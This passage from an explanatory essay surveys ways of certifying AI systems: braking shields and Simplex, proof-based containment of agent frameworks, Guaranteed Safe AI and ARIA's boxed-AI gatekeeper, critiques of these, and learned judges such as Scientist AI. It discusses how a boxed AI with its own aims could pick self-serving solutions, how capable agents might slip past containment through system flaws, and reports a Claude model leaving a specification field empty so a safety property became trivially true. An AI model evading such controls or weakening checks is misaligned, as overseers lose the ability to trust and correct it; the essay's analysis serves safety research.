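A proof about a network's outputs alone doesn't show what happens when the network controls a machine. For the drone task, the designers joined the controller to a second network that imitates the drone's motion. The proof of stability therefore depends on how closely that network's imitation matches a real drone.

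### Checking each action before it happens

People can also check an actor's choices one at a time, without proving anything about the network that makes them. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. Twice a second, a learned driver proposes a new speed. The certifier allows the proposal only if the car could still stop in time afterwards:

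d − t × (v + v′) / 2 ≥ v′² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the current speed, v′ the proposed speed, t the half-second step and a the braking deceleration. The left side is the distance remaining after the step, and the right side is the distance the car then needs to stop.

With the obstacle 20 m away, the driver proposes to reach 12 m/s. The car would average 11 m/s during the step and cover 5.5 m, so 14.5 m would remain. Stopping from 12 m/s takes 144 / 10 = 14.4 m, so the action passes with 10 cm to spare. With the obstacle 19 m away, only 13.5 m would remain, so the certifier rejects the action and the car holds its speed. The table shows the next step of this case.

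| Distance to obstacle | Proposed action | Distance left after the step | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 m | Speed up to 12 m/s | 13.5 m | 14.4 m | Refused |
| 19 m | Hold 10 m/s | 14.0 m | 10.0 m | Allowed |
| 14 m | Hold 10 m/s | 9.0 m | 10.0 m | Refused |
| 14 m | Brake to 7.5 m/s | 9.6 m | 5.6 m | Allowed |

Full braking uses exactly the distance the calculation sets aside, so the car still has 4 m to spare when it stops. This leads to a proof that holds for any driver, even one that is badly trained or trying to crash. The car starts with enough room to stop, every allowed action leaves enough room to stop, and braking is available whenever the certifier refuses everything else.

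The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, the sensors are accurate and the brakes deliver their full 5 m/s², which they may not do on a wet road. A certifier can allow for movement, but it must then be more cautious. Suppose the obstacle might be a person walking towards the car at 2 m/s. During the half-second step and 2.4 seconds of braking from 12 m/s, that person could come 5.8 m closer. The car may then speed up only if the person is at least 25.7 m away.

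Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this pattern in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A switch compares the machine's state with a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. If the next step could take the machine out of that region, the simple controller takes over. For the car, the simple controller applies the brakes fully. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its advanced flight-control software with simpler software based on the older 747's.

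Simplex guarantees that the machine never leaves the recovery region if the model of its physics is right. The trusted base contains the simple controller, the switch, the sensors and the physical model. It excludes the complex controller, so the actor can be a neural network trained in any way. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for aircraft that use this approach.

For braking, physics supplies a formula for the safe region. In less tidy tasks, a computer can find the region by solving a game, as Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which an actor learns by trial and error. They call the resulting certifier a *shield*. The computer finds it in three steps:

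1. List every state in a simplified model of the environment, and mark those that break the specification.
2. Mark any other state in which, whatever the actor does, some response from the environment leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to mark.

The unmarked states are safe, and the shield allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to another unmarked state. Romein and Bal worked backwards through awari in a similar way. The method carries over unusually directly from games to safety because the shield is a winning strategy against the environment. But the list of states soon becomes too long. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

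A shield can give the actor a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any dangerous choice. Neither version requires changing how the actor learns. A shield can also prevent accidents during training. But an actor trained behind a shield may never experience the result of a dangerous action, so it may still propose such actions and need the shield permanently.

Both designs guarantee that the system is safe, but not that the actor gets anything done. For example, a car that brakes at every shadow still meets its safety specification. A useful system therefore needs both a good actor and a sound certifier, and engineers can improve the actor without repeating the safety proof.

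### Treating the AI model as the opponent

Unlike the car, an AI agent that works on a computer has no braking distance. It acts through an *agentic framework*, ordinary software that turns a model's output into effects such as reading a file or calling another program. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a safety property of the framework while assuming nothing about the model. The proof treats the model as the opponent, as the car example treats the environment, so it has to cover every action the model could request.

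At each step, the framework is in some state s and the model requests an action a. The framework then produces an event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. A policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′), is true for acceptable steps and false for all others. If the framework rejects a request, the event is simply "no effect". The central theorem makes two assumptions:

- In a simplified model of the framework, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests.
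- A detailed model of the framework *refines* the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and every detailed step has a matching simplified step with the same requested action and a corresponding event. Whenever the simplified step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one.

It follows that every step of the detailed model satisfies the policy, whatever the AI does. In any run of the detailed model, each step has a simplified counterpart, and joining these counterparts gives a simplified run with the same sequence of requests. Every step of the simplified run satisfies the policy by the first assumption, so every step of the detailed run satisfies it by the second.

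The result applies to a deployed system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework's list of actions, a further assumption called *effect exclusivity*.

Moon and Varshney tested the idea on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface of four action types. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with tools for checking proofs about programs, and compiled the verified program into Python. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

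The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions that link the two models, effect exclusivity, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw output into one of the permitted action types. It doesn't include the AI model, its prompts, or its training. A developer can therefore switch to a newer model without changing its training or repeating the proof. The trusted base is still larger than for a proof in Lean, because Dafny relies on a large automated solver instead of a small kernel.

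Moon and Varshney say the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, which is right for requests that go through the framework. But effect exclusivity also depends on Python, the operating system and the hardware, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around them. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that existed for nearly a decade before its discovery, and they recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

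The guarantee also depends on keeping the interface narrow. If an approved tool can run any command, approving that tool approves every command. Even with narrower tools, an agent could read a private file in the permitted folder and email its contents with an approved tool without breaking any of PocketFlow's three rules. The method cannot certify properties such as honesty, because they depend on what the AI's words mean.

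Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, so there was a risk that the specification would just describe what the code already did. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also repeated the work with the code visible. On a program whose features didn't match the template they supplied, the model that could see the code left one field empty, which made part of the safety property trivially true. Three automated quality checks did not detect this. The model wrote a nontrivial property when the code was hidden.

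The evidence so far is a workshop paper and one minimal framework. Companies use frameworks with many more types of action, and each type adds cases to the proof.

### Proving a system safe against a model of the world

Many harms depend on what happens after an AI system acts. An order for a DNA sequence may be routine or may help someone make a pathogen, and the order form looks the same in both cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes certifying an AI system's effects on the world. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

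They define a *Guaranteed Safe AI* system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets a condition for each:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes exact with enough computing power.
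- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary safety tests are at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can stop after a limited time and state how much it has not yet covered. They rank world models similarly, placing a learned simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom.

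The design works best where people can write down the rules, but human behaviour is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list everything a person might plausibly do, and the proof would have to hold in every case. A longer list makes the system safer but limits what it can do.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for the world model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps should hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This is a reasonable way to acknowledge uncertainty, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With a one-in-1,000 chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

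They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people might not be able to read the AI's own model or use it in a proof. They argue more convincingly that writing a world model may be easier than explaining a network's decisions, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They accept that this could vary by field.

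Guaranteed Safe AI does not restrict how the actor is trained. If the proof succeeds, the actor can be a network that nobody understands. But a proof about everything a large network might do faces the same obstacles as network verification. Verifying each output or plan before use is therefore likely more practical, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this.

They also want the system to monitor for signs that its world model is wrong. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the main system follows a full set of rules in the conditions its world model describes, while the backup has to satisfy only a core of safety rules, under weaker assumptions. This has the same structure as Simplex. A system can also run on a time limit and stop safely unless it passes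 verification again, so each proof has to cover less time.

The paper sets out a research programme and reports no working system. Its examples range from translating code between programming languages, which is close to existing work, to stabilising the climate.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

Dalrymple also led an attempt to build such a system at the British agency ARIA. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job. One suggested job was balancing the electricity grid, which cost the UK £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

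ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for research proposals, explains how the parts would fit together. Human experts write the world model and the specification with help from AI assistants. A more powerful AI, too dangerous to use directly, runs in a secure box. It receives a task and returns a solution, such as a control program for the grid, with a certificate that the solution meets the specification. A formally verified checker could examine the certificate. If the world model is uncertain, the gatekeeper can estimate an upper limit on each plan's probability of harm and reject the plan if that limit is above a threshold. When verification fails, a backup policy takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

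The boxed AI is the prover and also produces the actor, so the plan does not keep prover and actor separate. The plan's safety depends on the box, the checker, the world model and the specification. ARIA also wanted the certificate to show that the solution was unique. If many solutions met the specification, a boxed AI with aims of its own could pick the one that best served those aims, and a checker that only tested solutions against the specification would accept it.

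ARIA planned to change the actor's training as well. In the call, it sought policies trained both to do a task well and to come with safety guarantees over a limited period. Developers would also start from an existing frontier model and train separate copies of it for different jobs, including building world models and verifying safety. ARIA hoped to disprove the claim that training an AI to produce provably safe solutions could never be economically competitive, but it has since changed course.

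## What a certificate does not cover

In 2009 Erik van der Werf and Mark Winands reported that Black, who moves first, can capture everything on a 4×7 Go board and win by 28 points. In 2026 Kharma and Schintke solved the same board with Sanko and found that Black can win by only 12. Neither program made an error. The results differ because the teams used different rules about repetition, and a proof holds only for the rules used to produce it.

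Van der Werf and Winands used simplified rules, designed so that a position's value does not depend on how the players reached it. Kharma and Schintke used the stricter rule that forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. That rule is in the official Chinese rules and is common in computer Go.

To find out where the results part, they replayed the older program's best line of 31 moves under the stricter rule. Every move was legal, and Black still owned the whole board at the end. They then solved the positions in the line one by one, starting from the last. Black could still win everything after move 26, but not after move 25. White's published reply at move 26 is therefore a mistake under the stricter rule. A different move, at the point G2, holds Black to a win by 3. (Black gets the full 12 points by playing differently earlier on.)

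If Black attacks after G2, White captures a stone, and Black's natural recapture would recreate an earlier position, which is banned. Under the simplified rules, Black can pass to lift the ban, then recapture and kill White's main group. Under the stricter rule, passing does not lift the ban. Any other move on the board would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group alive.

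Few people would have expected the simplification to matter. The two sets of rules give the same value on every other board that researchers have solved under both, except the 2×2. Someone could have compared them on a dozen larger boards, found no difference and concluded that the simpler rules were a safe substitute.

### A valid proof and a wet road

The braking shield, which checks a learned driver's proposals, can fail in the same way. With an obstacle 20 m ahead, it let the car speed up from 10 to 12 m/s, which left 14.5 m to stop in. That was just enough for brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s every second. Suppose the road is wet and they manage only 4. The car then needs

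12² / (2 × 4) = 18 m

and has 14.5 m. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, the square of its speed at the obstacle is 12² − 2 × 4 × 14.5 = 28, so it hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h.

The proof is still valid, and a checker would accept it again after the crash. With the right figure for the brakes, the same shield would have kept the car from speeding up. The car would have held 10 m/s for one more step, begun to brake with 15 m left and stopped after 12.5 m.

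The designers could have assumed weaker brakes from the start, but then the car would hardly move in city traffic. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s². A car that always allowed for ice would have to keep 50 m clear at 10 m/s, even on a dry road where it can stop in 10 m.

### Three gaps between a proof and safety

A system with a valid certificate can still cause harm for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

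The specification may omit a harm. For example, a car's specification might require only that the car not hit an obstacle ahead. If the car brakes sharply and a lorry runs into it from behind, the car has still met its specification. Somebody has to think of the harm and add it to the specification, because better sensors or a longer proof would not fix the omission.

The world model may be wrong, as it was about the wet road. Measurement can help, and so can a more cautious model, though it would forbid more actions.

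The real system may also differ from the one in the proof. Worn brake pads could reduce the braking from 5 to 4 m/s² even on a dry road, and a mechanic could install an unverified version of the software. Inspection is the main remedy, but some differences are hard to see. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. Proofs about programs normally assume that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it, so an attacker who can flip bits can break that assumption without finding a flaw in the program.

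Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a software-testing library, makes a similar division in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The division has four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the gap between each level and the next is a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

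Board games have almost none of these gaps, because the rulebook supplies both the specification and the world model, and a position on one board is the same position on any other. The proof that checkers is a draw therefore applies to every game that people play under those rules. Even the 4×7 result, where the rules did matter, was easy to diagnose, because both sets of rules are written down exactly and anyone can repeat the analysis of the published line in under twenty seconds. A road accident is harder to diagnose because nobody has a complete rulebook for replaying the crash.

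The main weakness of the analogy between solving games and certifying AI is that research on games is about how to find a proof once the rules are fixed. If AI systems can now find many proofs easily, and most of the remaining danger lies in the specification, the world model and the physical machine, then the choice of search method and training target matters less for safety than the game results suggest.

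### Guarantees about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, believe that people can close these gaps well enough to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. They would put similar checks on data centres, chip factories, drones and DNA synthesis machines, so that a terrorist group trying to release an engineered virus would face a check at every stage. They add that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find the weakness.

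Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to establish that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the failure of the lander that carried the rover Perseverance to Mars in 2021. They had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

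Dickson is right on this point, because a proof rules out an event only within the model. The proof that the car could not hit the obstacle applied only to the dry-road model. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument therefore depends on their further claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, gives a more careful defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model does not have to be exact as long as everything in it is true. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. This also weakens Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson points out that Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which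 produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But a model that uses ranges can cover unmeasured quantities. The car's shield needs only a lower limit on the tyres' grip, which can be set without measuring the state of every tyre.

Ranges that are both true and useful are hard to find. A critic commenting on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can find them. That criticism is too strong for braking, where engineers can measure how tyres behave on wet roads and build the worst case into the shield. It is much more plausible for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because the only range certain to cover their reactions may be so wide that no conversation would pass.

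One of Ammann's examples shows how easily the two standards get confused. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs in the simulation were enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has a certified limit on how far the real ball can stray from the simulated one. The robot is evidence that a simple model can support good play, which is what an actor needs, but a certifier would need that limit.

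### Noticing that the model is wrong

Ammann's second line of defence, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, is a monitor that hands control to a backup when the world model seems wrong. The same critic replies that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, so a monitor is still useful for detecting signs that the model is wrong.

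A monitor helps only if the error shows up while there is still time to act. On the wet road, the error first shows when the car brakes. After half a second the car is travelling at 10 m/s instead of the predicted 9.5. It has 9 m left and needs 12.5 m to stop. The monitor can report the discrepancy, but the car is already braking as hard as it can, so no backup could prevent the crash. If the car had tested its brakes gently on an empty stretch of road, the shield could have switched to the lower braking figure in time. A designer who relies on monitoring therefore has to make sure that errors in the model show up while the system can still recover.

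Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a certifier keeps checking that the system can still recover, as the car's shield does at every step. This is a good answer where a safe fallback exists, but it helps less with actions whose harm appears long afterwards, such as releasing dangerous instructions, which nobody can take back.

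### Certainty or a bound

Dickson thinks supporters of these proposals are promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and rough estimates, because a proof can also show that a probability stays within a limit, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C.

Tegmark and Omohundro write as though they want certainty. They say that anyone who wants to be sure that an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must refuse to run versions that don't provably obey those requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less, so the objection applies more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper.

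A bound on the probability of failure may still be too weak for the most serious harms. Dickson notes that an estimated 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that a DNA machine will never produce one. A bound that holds for random orders also doesn't limit the risk from an attacker. If one in a million random DNA orders would get a dangerous sequence past the checks, an attacker would send such an order every time. A useful bound would have to hold for every possible order, and proving that is much closer to proving that failure cannot happen.

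Established engineering rules have a similar limit. Bridges rarely fall down, although nobody has proved any bridge safe in every respect. A program could check that a new design follows the rules, but people wrote those rules for engineers who want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that meets every rule and fails in some way the rules don't mention. If an untrusted AI produces the design, a proof that it follows the rules is weaker evidence that the bridge is safe than the same proof for a well-meaning engineer's design.

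### What a DNA machine would have to prove

The sharpest disagreement is over how much a safety proof has to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single cell, simpler than a human one. The human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot's effect on public opinion looks harder still to model, because an answer could end up in a speech or a stranger's inbox, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

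A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that this addresses a harder problem than the one people had proposed to solve, which was to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro likewise favours precise but coarse safety criteria, enforced by gatekeepers between an AI and the machinery it controls. For DNA, the criterion could be a list of sequences approved and signed by a biosafety board. The synthesiser would make only sequences with a valid signature. Proving this requires modelling the synthesiser and its cryptography, but not the human body.

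Dickson had grounds for reading the proposal more broadly. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that a biochemical design AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and proving that would depend on the biology. The narrower version, in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a board, is far more credible but guarantees less. The proof would show that the machine obeys the list, but the board would still have to judge what is harmful. If the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it and still be certified. A strict list would also delay researchers who need sequences that nobody has reviewed yet.

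### Whether better AI closes the gaps

Dickson also argued that AI would help too late. The sciences behind the necessary models have already absorbed millions of hours of expert work, so adding many AI systems at the level of a human expert might not transform them. By the time AI could transform them, it would already be dangerous.

The record since then partly supports each side. In the November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from only a specification, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI systems have since proved properties of widely used software, with proofs millions of lines long. But Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted only that it would help with models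 and specifications. Proofs about compression libraries and messaging protocols are not evidence against that doubt, because software comes with an exact description of what each instruction does.

They do weaken another of Dickson's arguments. Dickson reasoned that if proofs about physical systems were remotely practical, they would be so valuable that several examples would immediately come to mind. But nobody had comparable proofs for more than a hundred software libraries in 2024 either, mostly because of the cost. There was also at least one partial example from the physical world. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved conditions under which advice from ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, keeps two aircraft apart. Their proof covers the motion of the aircraft but assumes that the aircraft respond properly to the advice and don't break down.

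Tegmark would avoid one hard modelling problem by not deploying powerful neural networks. People would use the networks to discover algorithms, have them rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs, and run only the code. Tegmark argues that a scientist who invents a new way to fly a rocket to the space station doesn't need to be at the controls. This approach would separate the system that learns from the system that acts much more strongly than a separate certifier does. It relies on Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. Even then, the rocket code would need an accurate model of the rocket.

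### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose someone produced a correct proof that a particular design of DNA machine is safe. A buyer could check the proof on a laptop but could not easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the design. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet would find it even harder to check for a match, because the company could show the proof for one system and run another. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would create new security risks.

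The proposed answer is hardware that can identify itself. A passage quoted in the comments on Dickson's essay describes sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret cryptographic keys. Only a genuine, intact machine could then sign a fresh message with its key, which would let a distant customer confirm that the right key is still in place. The signature would not show that the factory built the machine correctly before installing the key, or that the sensors detect every kind of tampering. The method would reduce the need to inspect machines after they leave the factory, but people would still have to inspect the factory.

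In defence of the approach, Ammann rightly points out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least lets others examine them. Someone who reads the car's proof can see the figure of 5 m/s² and ask about rain, whereas a good record of test drives may not show that every test took place on a dry road.

### What the incompleteness results show

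Two recent papers claim a deeper limit that would remain even with a perfect world model. Both build on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists every digit.

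Chaitin showed that a sound system of proof can establish high complexity only up to some fixed limit. A program could search all possible proofs for one of a statement of the form "K(x) is greater than 1,000,000 bits", then print that x. It would need, say, 10,000 bits of fixed code plus 20 bits to write the number 1,000,000. If it found such a proof, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed a string that provably needs more than 1,000,000. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the statement is true of most long strings.

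Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to safety policies. Here x records a single interaction, made up of the input, the AI's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes a sound verifier whose proofs a computer can list one by one. The theorem is that for every sufficiently large n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

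P(x) and K(x) > n

Hasan also assumes that there are enough compliant cases for some to have very high complexity, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all of those.

The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The verifier cannot prove the combined statement that a case complies and has high complexity, but Chaitin's result already rules out proving the complexity part. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose a bank's policy is that no payment may exceed £500, and the record of a £20 payment includes a million random digits. The record has enormous complexity, but a verifier only has to read the amount to prove that the payment complies. In general, if a computer can always work out whether a single case complies, a verifier that can follow the steps of a computation can prove compliance in every case that complies. Hasan's example of a minimum stopping distance is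 a policy of this kind.

Real incompleteness arises for broader claims, such as that a program will never do something forbidden on any input, but Rice's theorem had already implied that. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. That is good practice, but it would not overcome this limit, because nobody can attach a proof that does not exist in the verifier's system.

Even if Hasan's conclusion were correct, it would describe only a loss of completeness. Hasan assumes that the verifier is sound, so the result gives no reason to think a certifier might pass something unsafe.

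In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, argues that any set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The guardrails considered are ones that block a prompt once they can establish that it is unacceptable.

Vassilev's proof has a gap like Hasan's. The true statement it shows to be unprovable is that every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n, which describes the prompt's complexity and not whether it is harmful. A request for bomb-making instructions followed by a million random digits is extremely complex, yet a simple filter could recognise the request. Vassilev also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, so the proof does not produce a harmful prompt that gets past the policy.

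Vassilev's setting shows why it matters what a system does when it finds no proof. If a guardrail blocks only what it can prove harmful, an attack could succeed through any gap in its proofs. The same gap would make a certifier that allows only what it can prove safe less useful, because it would refuse some safe actions. The car's shield is the second kind of system, since it brakes unless it can show that the proposed action is safe. Incompleteness therefore threatens safety only in systems that allow whatever they can't prove dangerous.

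Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of verdicts could exist in principle. There are far too many prompts for anyone to compile it, but that is a limit on resources rather than the kind of limit Chaitin proved.

The paper's practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and update their rules to cover them, and NIST (2026) announced the proof as support for this "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to security. Empirical evidence supports the approach more strongly than the proof does. Vassilev cites experiments in which attacks through prompts succeeded against AI agents almost every time, and KataGo's defences have also been defeated repeatedly. Vassilev also gives the example of a request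 to show how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If a guardrail misjudges this request, the cause is ambiguous language and an incomplete specification rather than a theorem of logic.

An earlier paper, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, led to similar confusion. It argues from the theory of computation that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, notes that popular accounts presented this as proof that it is impossible to design complex AI without unintended consequences, which would also have undermined the established field of formal verification. Like Rice's theorem, results of this kind leave engineers free to choose designs they can verify and reject the rest, including some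 that would have been safe.

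## Certifiers that are learned, and the errors they share with the actor

A bank can write a payment limit as a number, but nobody has an exact definition of honesty, most kinds of harm, or advice that suits the customer. A certifier that checks for these has to be a trained judge, a model that has learned from examples which outputs or actions to approve.

Separation from the actor matters more for a judge than for a prover. A prover can safely share the actor's blind spots because a sound checker rejects its false claims. Nothing checks a judge this way, so if the judge approves a harmful action, the action goes ahead. The judge is therefore part of the trusted base, and it adds safety only when it is right and the actor is wrong.

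### What a judge gives up

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates what is lost by relying on a learned certifier. It considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each change. A learned gate scores each change and accepts those above a threshold. Safe changes tend to score higher than unsafe ones, but the scores overlap.

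Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the developer sets the threshold so high that only one unsafe change in a million gets through, only about 87 safe changes in a million will get through. A sound verifier that can prove that half of the safe changes are safe would accept 500,000 in a million, and no unsafe ones.

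The result depends heavily on how well the judge tells the two groups apart. By the same formula, a judge whose curves are three standard deviations apart would accept about 40,000 safe changes in a million. At five standard deviations it would accept about 600,000, more than the verifier. Scrivens reports separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three test systems, but a judge with more information might separate the groups much better.

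Scrivens also tried a verifier on changes to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but its guarantee against accepting unsafe changes depends on estimates of how strongly a change can affect the model. Without an exact definition of "safe", people can't use a verifier and have to choose between a judge and no certifier.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

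Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a judge whose training differs from the actor's from the start. In their view, an AI system is dangerous when it combines intelligence, the means to affect the world and goals of its own. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The answer is an average over all the plausible theories, weighted by how well each fits the data and how short it is. Every extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

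Suppose an AI agent asks to delete some old backup files. One theory, with a weight of 70%, is that other copies exist, which makes the chance of harm 0.1%. The other, with a weight of 30%, is that these are the only copies, which makes it 40%. The average is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 40% = 12.07%

A judge that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and probably allow the deletion, but one that used the averaged estimate would block it at any threshold below 12%.

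The proposed guardrail handles vague rules similarly. It considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. Like the braking shield, it checks each action before it happens, but it bases its decision on an estimate.

### Why build it differently

Developers usually train a language model first to continue human text and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first stage can teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second rewards it for telling people what they want to hear. A judge trained this way might give a false verdict to serve some aim, and its developers might not notice.

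Scientist AI's training would change both stages, as described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. First, the developers would rewrite the training text so that "this drug is safe" becomes "this author wrote that the drug is safe". The model would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Second, the training would never reward an answer for what happens after the model gives it, a property LawZero calls *consequence invariance*.

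Bengio and colleagues also expect such a predictor to become safer with more computing power. Its training has one ideal result, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the predictor closer to it. An agent with a badly chosen goal may instead become more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing that goal.

The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI might get around it. This is a major disadvantage compared with formal proof, where a small program can check the work of a far more capable prover.

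Bengio and colleagues' short-term plan also gives up much of the separation. They would adapt an existing language model to act as the guardrail, and train a new model from scratch only later. The adapted model would have learned from much the same text as the agents it judges, and in much the same way.

### How strong is the safety argument?

A formal argument followed in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden aims. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

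chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when their parameters are random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

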